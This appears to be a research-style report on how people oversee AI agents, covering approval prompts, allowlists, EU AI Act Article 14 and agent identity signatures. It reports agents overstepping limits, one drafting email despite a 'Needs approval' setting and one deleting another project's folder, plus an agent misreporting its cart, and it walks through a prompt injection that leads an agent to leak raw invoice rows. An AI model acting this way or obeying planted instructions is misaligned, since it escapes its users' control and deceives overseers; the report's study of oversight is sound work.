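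Participants had to get a passing result before handing in their work. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks, or 27.8%. In the second round, after they had seen how their solutions actually performed, they did so in 18 of 35, or 51.4%. The feedback may have made them more careful, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

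Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the solution. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't rely on catching missed defects by asking reviewers to flag the approvals they are unsure about.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking might not have caught the defects they missed. Still, the figures suggest how much time careful supervision can take. At 10.8 minutes per request, the administrator in the capacity example would get through eight requests a day instead of 18.

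Visible activity was a poor guide to who was checking well. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measures of heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and participants were no more likely overall to resolve silent defects that came after a visible failure than those that came before one.

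The experiment doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, so some participants probably looked at the code but couldn't see what was wrong. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent or a passing check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which 2,784 participants did a data-labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer of them. A gatekeeper faces a similar extra effort if refusing an agent means opening a menu, giving a reason and writing to a colleague.

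#### When deference makes sense

Following a machine is sensible if it judges better than the person does. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers would have stopped far more of the dangerous commands if they had adopted auto mode's answers than they did on their own.

A person who always defers to the machine's check adds nothing to it. The testers judged independently, yet they caught very little that auto mode missed. Combining the two checks would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. If the testers had seen auto mode's verdicts first and gone along with them, even that gain could have disappeared.

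Approval can also become a formality when people defer to each other. A host may admit a notetaker because a colleague brought it, and the colleague may well know why it is there. But the colleague might assume the host will object if anything is wrong, while the host assumes the colleague has already looked into it. Both would then have approved the agent without checking what it does with the recording.

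### Approval as a formality

Some gatekeepers have the time and skill to decide but no real freedom to refuse. A manager may have promised a client that its notetaker can attend, or an organisation may praise administrators for clearing requests quickly and never ask what they approved. Approval is then a formality, even if the gatekeeper reads each request carefully.

Asking for a written reason doesn't necessarily help, because giving one can also become a formality. At the two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 37.7% of alerts without any recorded reason. Several of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians chose "other" without explaining why. Even a sensible reason such as "will monitor" is only a statement of intent, and somebody would have to check the patient's notes to learn whether the monitoring happened.

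#### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively.
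2. The available evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore offer a false sense of security, and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer and avoid accountability themselves.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

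Workload is part of the problem. In February 2025 the Financial Times cited Green, a professor at the Ford School, on the tight schedules and many cases that human overseers face (Ford School, 2025). Even so, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws.

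Green's argument is about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but it also applies to admission checks when an organisation allows in agents that it would have kept out if it had no check. Whether a check protects people or exposes them can therefore depend on what the organisation would have done without it. Suppose that 20 unwanted agents try to enter an organisation's confidential meetings each month, and that hosts refuse 30% of them. If the organisation would otherwise have allowed agents into those meetings, the check keeps out six. If it would otherwise have enforced a complete ban, the check lets in 14 that would have stayed outside.

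#### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

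Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although automated systems and their designers had shaped what the operators could see and do. The captain of the USS John S. McCain was in a similar position.

A meeting host could become a moral crumple zone if a notetaker leaked a confidential conversation. The log would show that the host clicked "Admit", but not that the request had left out where the transcript would go or that the host's employer had never said which notetakers were acceptable.

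Focusing on the host also leaves out the other participants. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about human oversight focus on the operator, when the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. Blaming the host after a leak would not have given the other people in the meeting any say over the recording.

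#### The case for a named approver

The best reply to Green is that a named approver creates responsibility and an opportunity to refuse, neither of which exists if agents enter automatically. Even a host who catches only one unwanted agent in seven keeps out some that would otherwise enter. People affected by the decision also know whom to ask about it, which is harder to work out when an agent enters under a default setting that nobody remembers choosing.

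Responsibility may also improve the decision itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An administrator who is accountable only for how fast the queue moves lacks that incentive to be accurate.

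Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest that the ability to oversee an agent isn't fixed, since skilled participants resolved more than half of the silent defects. This weakens the broad claim that people cannot oversee agents, but it doesn't help an organisation that gives the job to whoever is hosting, without training or feedback.

The reply therefore works best when the approver can realistically refuse and has enough time and information to judge when to do so. If an employer provides none of these, the approver's name goes in the log but the approval offers very little protection. Green's demand for evidence applies in either case, because having an approver doesn't show which kind of check an organisation has.

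### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of the kind Green criticises, although it requires more than a human presence. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others are stand-alone systems in listed fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields.

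An ordinary meeting notetaker is not normally high-risk, so Article 14 gives a host no general right to a well-designed admission request. A notetaker that also scored job applicants during interviews might count as high-risk under the employment heading. Even then, Article 14 would cover oversight of the system while it is in use, not the decision to let it into the call.

For a high-risk system, the company that provides it must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to that task must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

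- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of the possible tendency towards automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resist it. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that a passing check did not guarantee correct code, and most of them still missed the silent defect in the first round. The power to override is more concrete, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per person, so an overseer could have every power it lists and still lack the time to use them.

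A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

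None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the part of the Digital Omnibus that concerns AI. That part became law while governments were still negotiating the part about cookies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), sets these dates:

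| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems in the listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

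Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment system first sold to private employers in November 2027 would never have to meet Article 14 unless its design changed significantly.

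## What the request tells the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper with plenty of time and real freedom to refuse can still decide badly if the request leaves out what matters. To judge an arriving agent, a gatekeeper needs to know:

- who operates it, meaning the person or company responsible for what it does;
- who invited it;
- what it will see and do;
- where the data goes;
- how to remove it.

The gatekeeper's answer could depend on who invited the agent, who keeps the data it records, and what they use that data for. A host might welcome a notetaker that a client invited and that stores its transcript with the client, but refuse the same notetaker if its vendor kept the transcript to train AI models.

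Few requests cover all five. The table compares requests from a notetaker in a meeting lobby, an app that someone adds to a chat service such as Slack or Discord, and a coding agent that prompts for confirmation. The entries describe typical cases, and products vary.

| | Meeting lobby | Chat-app installation screen | Confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | A name that the agent supplies | The app's name, often with its developer | The approver already knows |
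| Who invited it | Sometimes, as with Zoom's link between an agent and its user | Usually the person installing it | The approver already knows |
| What it will see and do | At most, that it will record | A list of permissions | The next action only |
| Where the data goes | Not shown | Usually left to a privacy policy | Shown only if the action sends something |
| How to remove it | Not shown | Usually not shown | Sometimes shown, not always correctly |

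The lobby shows the host little more than a name, even though a host usually knows less about the agent than a programmer answering a prompt does. The installation screen gives the most detail about access, but a permission to read messages doesn't show what the app will do with them.

Information about removing a permission can be wrong as well as missing. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked to delete files in a folder, its warning suggested that the permission would end when the user started a new task. But the old task kept the permission and could use it again if reopened. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission within the app. A user who relied on the warning would have granted more than they meant to.

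Even an honest request can't list everything an agent will do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that an agent often works out which data it needs only while carrying out a task. A notetaker's work is fairly predictable, but members of a chat group may give a general assistant tasks that its operator never anticipated. A request to admit that assistant could still state what it will be able to reach.

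### Permission screens on phones

Adding the missing facts helps only if people read and understand them. Just before a user installed an app, Android phones used to list everything it could access. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users about this list and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was almost the same among the 24 people observed. Four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed, including two who thought the page contained legal terms.

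The survey also asked each person what three permissions allowed. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones, though about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Some of the mistakes were serious. The permission to place calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", with the words "Directly call phone numbers" in smaller type. About 35% of people correctly answered that the app could place calls, and 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card.

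Later attempts did little better. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) reports that 13% of participants clicked to view the permissions in a study by Rajivan and colleagues, four years after the work by Felt and colleagues. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) cites a study by Kelley and colleagues in which even simplified displays did not improve understanding.

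In 2015 Android switched to permission dialogs that appear while someone is using an app. Users have to answer them before they can continue, so they can hardly miss them, but they may still misunderstand what they are granting. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested 359 Android and iPhone users on such dialogs. Only 6.1% correctly identified everything the permissions covered. One Android dialog asked whether to let an app "make and manage phone calls". Agreeing also let the app read a unique number that identifies the phone, which only 16 of the 68 people who saw the question realised. The dialog didn't mention the number, so the others hadn't necessarily been careless.

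Explaining why an app wants access doesn't necessarily help either. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed location requests from three imaginary apps to 2,579 Android users in the United States. The requests gave no reason, an informative reason, an uninformative one, or one that mentioned advertising. The reasons had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Afterwards, only 32% could identify the last reason they had seen.

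Whether participants shared their location depended heavily on the type of app. About 98% shared it with the ride-hailing app, 83% with the local news app and 57% with the wallpaper app, which didn't need it. People seem to have relied largely on what they already knew about such apps. A host can likewise work out that a notetaker has to hear the meeting, but not where the recording goes.

### A forbidden result from permitted steps

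Someone who reads and understands every word of a request can still approve something harmful, because the harm may come from a combination of steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
2. While working, the agent reads a note from a vendor in which an attacker has planted instructions.
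3. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Everything in the final request looks right. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Studying the request more closely wouldn't help the user, because it doesn't show what the agent put in the file.

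Admission requests can also hide risks that come from combining permissions. Suppose an agent asks to join a workspace with permission to read a confidential channel and to post in a channel that clients can see. Many useful agents need one permission or the other. An agent with both could copy confidential messages to clients, but an installation screen would probably list the permissions as two separate, ordinary items.

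#### Four ways to present a request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display would help people catch such cases. Their experiment measured approval of an agent's actions, not admission to a shared space. Each of the 80 participants judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Some violations were visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, while others depended on what the agent had done earlier.

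The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact details:** the same, plus the precise details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log:** the exact details, the user's original restriction and a full record of the agent's steps in time order.
- **Consequence summary:** the same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated just above the buttons.

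In the invoice case, the summary began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did not label this a violation, so participants had to compare the action with the restriction themselves.

The d′ column gives people's sensitivity, calculated from the two approval rates.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
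|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the summary refused more requests, both legitimate and unsafe, than people who saw the conventional prompt. Their higher d′ suggests that they were also better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. If d′ had stayed at 1.26, people who approved 85.8% of legitimate requests would also have approved about 43% of unsafe ones, but they approved 24.2%. However, the median decision took twice as long with the summary as with the conventional prompt.

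Most of the gain came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the summary. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated the summary's advantage over the log at 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The summary may therefore have been no better than the log. The two shorter prompts also left out the user's restriction, so part of the log's advantage may come just from telling people about it.

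The summary did not help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a link running through several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they may behave differently from people who review requests as part of their job. Half of the requests were bad, far more than most gatekeepers would see. Suppose only one request in a thousand were bad and people approved good and bad requests at the same rates as in the experiment. In every 100,000 requests, replacing the conventional prompt with the summary would stop about 31 more bad ones and turn away about 5,800 more acceptable ones. In practice, people would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds because of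 the prevalence effect.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record of its steps and four using a redesigned display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong.

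Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the redesign, too small a difference to mean much. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the redesign did not help them catch more errors. It did help them correctly reject answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the redesign and 3.6 with the ordinary record. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and the data are only just inconsistent with no effect. If the effect is real, it matters because people who feel confident in a wrong answer are probably less likely to ask a colleague or check another source before going ahead.

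The redesigned display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met, according to the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

Other experiments had more encouraging results. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy most closely when they used the consequence summary. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about records of coding agents' work. They took an average of 44.0 seconds with a new visual display and 99.7 seconds with the agent's standard log, and the paper concludes that the display also helped them understand what had happened.

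Neither result rules out false confidence in real use. In *From Watching to Steering*, people answered specific questions, such as where an error lay, whereas a gatekeeper doesn't know whether there is an error. The consequence summaries shown to participants were also all accurate. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias they hoped to reduce, and they call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries.

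### Who writes the description

The agent asking for permission is a poor source for the description, because whatever has gone wrong with its behaviour may also have affected its account. In the invoice example, the attacker's note led the agent to copy the raw rows. The attacker could have used the same note to make the agent describe the file as a summary.

An agent's account of its actions can mislead someone even when no attacker is involved. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used an agent to order a pizza with some side dishes. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

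The company behind an agent also has an interest in getting it approved. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested how 960 people responded to different wordings of phone apps' requests. They compared a vague request for camera access with one that named a specific purpose and promised that the app would not collect personal data. People were more likely to approve the second request and felt better informed about their decision, although the only evidence for the promise was the request itself.

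This seems to conflict with Berke and Johnson's finding that reasons made no difference. The difference may be because Elbitar and colleagues told participants to read each request carefully, while most people in Berke and Johnson's experiment couldn't recall the reason they had seen. If so, a misleading description may most influence the gatekeepers who read it carefully. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that a significant share of apps' explanations understate the access the apps request, and that most developers describe the benefits to users but leave out how they will use the data.

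Hossain and colleagues therefore took their summaries from a separate monitor that never reads the agent's account of itself. It works as follows:

1. A recorder captures each action the agent takes, with its exact details and effects.
2. When the agent creates a file, the monitor records the origin of everything that went into it. The file report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it.
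3. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction. It classes the action as allowed, as a violation or, if the record is incomplete, as unknown.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 prohibited actions. It flagged 107, missed seven and classed six as unknown. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a complete record, but only 64% when parts of the record were missing. A trusted source is therefore not enough if it cannot observe everything the agent does.

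On the same principle, a meeting platform could supply some of the facts in an admission request. It has its own record of which account an agent connected from and whether the agent receives audio, video or chat. Zoom can also link some agents to the user they work for. But the platform can't observe what a vendor does with a transcript after the call. The request could present those details as the vendor's claims, separately from what the platform has checked, and show when the vendor has provided none.

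## Allowlists and other standing permissions

Instead of showing a request to a gatekeeper, a platform can compare it with a list that somebody wrote earlier. An allowlist works as follows:

1. The software reads some feature of an incoming request, such as the agent's name, the account it uses or the type of action it wants to take.
2. The software looks for an entry on the list that matches.
3. If it finds one, the request passes without anybody seeing it.
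4. If it finds none, the software refuses the request or asks a person.

A person still makes the decision, but they make it when they write the allowlist entry, before they can see the requests it will let through. The list then passes every matching request, good or bad.

Deciding in advance which agents to admit leaves more time to check the others. The community administrator in the earlier capacity example had time to check only 18 of 60 daily requests. If the other 42 came from agents the administrator had already vetted, an allowlist could admit those automatically, and the administrator could check the remaining 18 properly. The list would also be as strict at the end of a long day as at the beginning.

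Claude Code users can write standing rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

### Entries that cover too much

An allowlist entry is too broad if it matches requests that its writer would have refused. Anthropic published figures on how often this happens with Claude Code, based on users' settings in June 2026. The figures concern approval of an agent's actions rather than admission to a shared space, and they cover entries for shell commands, which are typed instructions that do things such as start programs or move files.

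| Standing permission | How common |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule allowing some or all shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed a general-purpose interpreter | Another 43% |
| Had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The wording suggests that the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users. If so, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had in effect allowed Claude to run any code. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

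A typical allowlist rule, `Bash(python:*)`, lets an agent run any command that starts with "python" without asking the user. The user may have added it to stop prompts about one harmless script. But `python` starts an interpreter, a program that runs any code written in its language, so the agent can write a new program and run it under the same rule. That program could delete folders, read saved passwords or send files to another computer. The user would get no prompt when it deleted files, even if the ordinary delete command still required approval.

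Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the automatic check. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

The settings data show that many people who stop answering prompts replace them with rules that hardly restrict the agent. They don't show how much harm these rules caused, and some of the users may have been working in disposable environments where a mistake does little damage. Anthropic also presented the figures as part of its case for auto mode.

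An entry on a workspace's allowlist can be too broad in the same way. Listing a general assistant permits whatever its users later ask of it, within the access it has, while the permission is fairly specific for an agent that only posts calendar reminders.

### Approvals that apply only within limits

A narrower rule can still save people from answering the same question repeatedly. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, software that reuses a person's approval only for actions within the same limits. It supervises agents that use outside tools, such as email and file systems, and works roughly like this:

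1. ConLeash intercepts an action and describes where the data comes from, where it will go, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it.
2. If the action breaks an absolute rule that the user has set, such as never emailing project files to outsiders, ConLeash blocks it.
3. If the action falls within an earlier approval in all four respects, it passes.
4. Otherwise ConLeash asks the user and offers approvals of different widths, such as one file, its folder or the whole project. It saves the answer for later actions.

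The third step is a comparison. Let an action have source s, destination d, sensitivity v and effect e, and let s′, d′, v′ and e′ be the limits of an earlier approval. The action passes only if:

**s ≤ s′, d ≤ d′, v ≤ v′ and e ≤ e′**

Here "≤" means "no broader or riskier than". Suppose a user lets an agent search the sales folder for prices. Another search in that folder needs no new approval, but a search of the user's entire home directory does, because its source is broader. An ordinary "Always Allow" button would allow both, since both use the same search tool.

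Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 actions in those sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Method | Boundary crossings caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always Allow" | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

"Always Allow" was bound to score zero, because it never checks an action again. The researchers also identified crossings by the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces, which favours ConLeash. Its 278 catches show that it applies the definition reliably, but not that it prevented 278 harmful actions. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the crossings may have been harmless. Some were not obviously harmless. In one session, an agent approved to work on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion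 as an ordinary file operation.

In a separate user study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission buttons. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash's permissions were narrower, so people could use them more often without giving the agent unrestricted use of a tool. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, but the group was small and their preference doesn't show that they were safer with it.

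ConLeash relies on an AI model to describe each action, and a wrong description can lead to a missed or unnecessary permission prompt. Describing an action also takes 4.69 seconds unless the system prepares the description beforehand. ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today". It also can't enforce a rule against inviting outsiders to calendar events, because it can't tell which email addresses belong to outsiders.

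A meeting platform could limit its allowlist entries in a similar way. An organisation might allow a notetaker only in meetings that a particular client attends, and only to receive audio, instead of allowing it in every meeting. The platform could enforce both limits, but it couldn't control what the vendor does with the transcript.

### When people write their own rules

People who set rules in advance might be expected to stop more unwanted actions than people who answer one prompt after another. Yan's experiment on approving an agent's actions found the opposite. The 34 people whose catch rate appeared earlier were one of three groups, with 113 participants in all. Every group supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which overreached, meaning that they went beyond the user's request. The groups used different designs:

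- **Asked every time:** the 34 people from the earlier comparison allowed or refused each action.
- **Automatic review:** an AI model passed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **Own rules:** before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

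The blocking rate for the last group is calculated from the published counts.

| | Asked every time | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked every time (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because they took time to write. They might save more time over a longer period.

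Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules didn't decide anything in advance. The next table shows what happened to all 245 overreaching actions that the 35 participants faced.

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
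| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions, 133 went ahead because the participant approved them when asked, and only 15 because of overly generous "allow" rules.

These participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Part of this gap could come from selection, because people who strongly objected to a category could choose "never" and would then see no prompts about it. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if participants would have refused every action that an "allow" or "never" rule settled, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

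Yan's experiment doesn't show why they approved more. Having already set a rule may have made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this explanation, and the designs differed in several ways. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so the people with the weakest protection didn't notice that anything was missing.

Some participants had good reason to avoid a firm rule. Three of the categories contained useful actions as well as overreaching ones, so "never" would have blocked both. But neither of the two actions in the private information category was part of the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and most of those 23 then let the agent read bank transactions and private messages. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information and answered everything else the same way, the group would have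 blocked 54% of overreaching actions instead of 40%. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, since they hadn't seen the day's actions.

Yan recruited extra people for the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference between the groups. Among the 94 participants recruited in the first round, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points. The more serious limitation is that the study simulated only one day, with no real consequences, and used four very broad categories. More specific rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask".

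A real product would also need a way to sort actions into categories, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. Yan built a separate prototype that used an AI model to classify tools from their descriptions. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan considers it too unreliable to serve as a security barrier on its own.

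An organisation that sets its meeting policy to "ask the host", which is Teams' default for detected bots, is also postponing the decision. Such a policy can be sensible, but its protection depends on the host's answer, and the host may be inattentive or lack information, as with any other request.

#### What existing agents offer

An "Ask" setting also protects people only if the software follows it. In their study of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for an email tool to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not ensure that they would be asked every time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had an associated permission, and users could not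 approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and could open Gmail without asking.

Such software changes quickly, and in October Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. Michael and Roesner's general description is still useful. They found that commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to let an AI reviewer decide, with users unable to control that reviewer in detail.

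Research proposals are more varied. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users set permissions for agents. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 systems, but no system had all three.

Nearly all the systems in the survey protect one user against an agent that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions. Only one considers malicious users in a setting with several users or agents. A chat group needs rules for that situation, because one member's permitted assistant may act against the other members' interests.

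### Claimed names and signed identities

Even a well-written allowlist entry fails if the wrong agent can match it. On the web, a program normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Any program can send any name, so a website that admits an agent by name also admits any other program that uses that name.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces the bare name with a cryptographic signature. It concerns admission to websites, but meeting platforms have the same problem with bots that supply their own names. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes its purpose as letting a website establish which service sent a request instead of taking the sender's word for it. The current draft, which Meunier and Major (2026) set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

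1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. The private key stays secret, and the operator publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request, and includes the address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can apply whatever rule it has for that address.

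Before the third step, the address is only another claim, and the draft forbids websites from basing any policy on it.

| | Self-reported name | Web Bot Auth signature |
|---|---|---|
| What an impostor needs | The name | The private key, or a captured signature that has not expired |
| What a match establishes | The sender used that name | Someone with a key published at that address signed the request |
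| Whether the agent behaves well | Not established | Not established |
| Which person sent the agent | Not established | Not established |

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid signature does not prove that the sender is an AI agent either.

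Signatures help more with allowlists than with lists of banned agents. An operator that wants to be let in has a reason to keep using the same address, but one that has been banned can set up a new one. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

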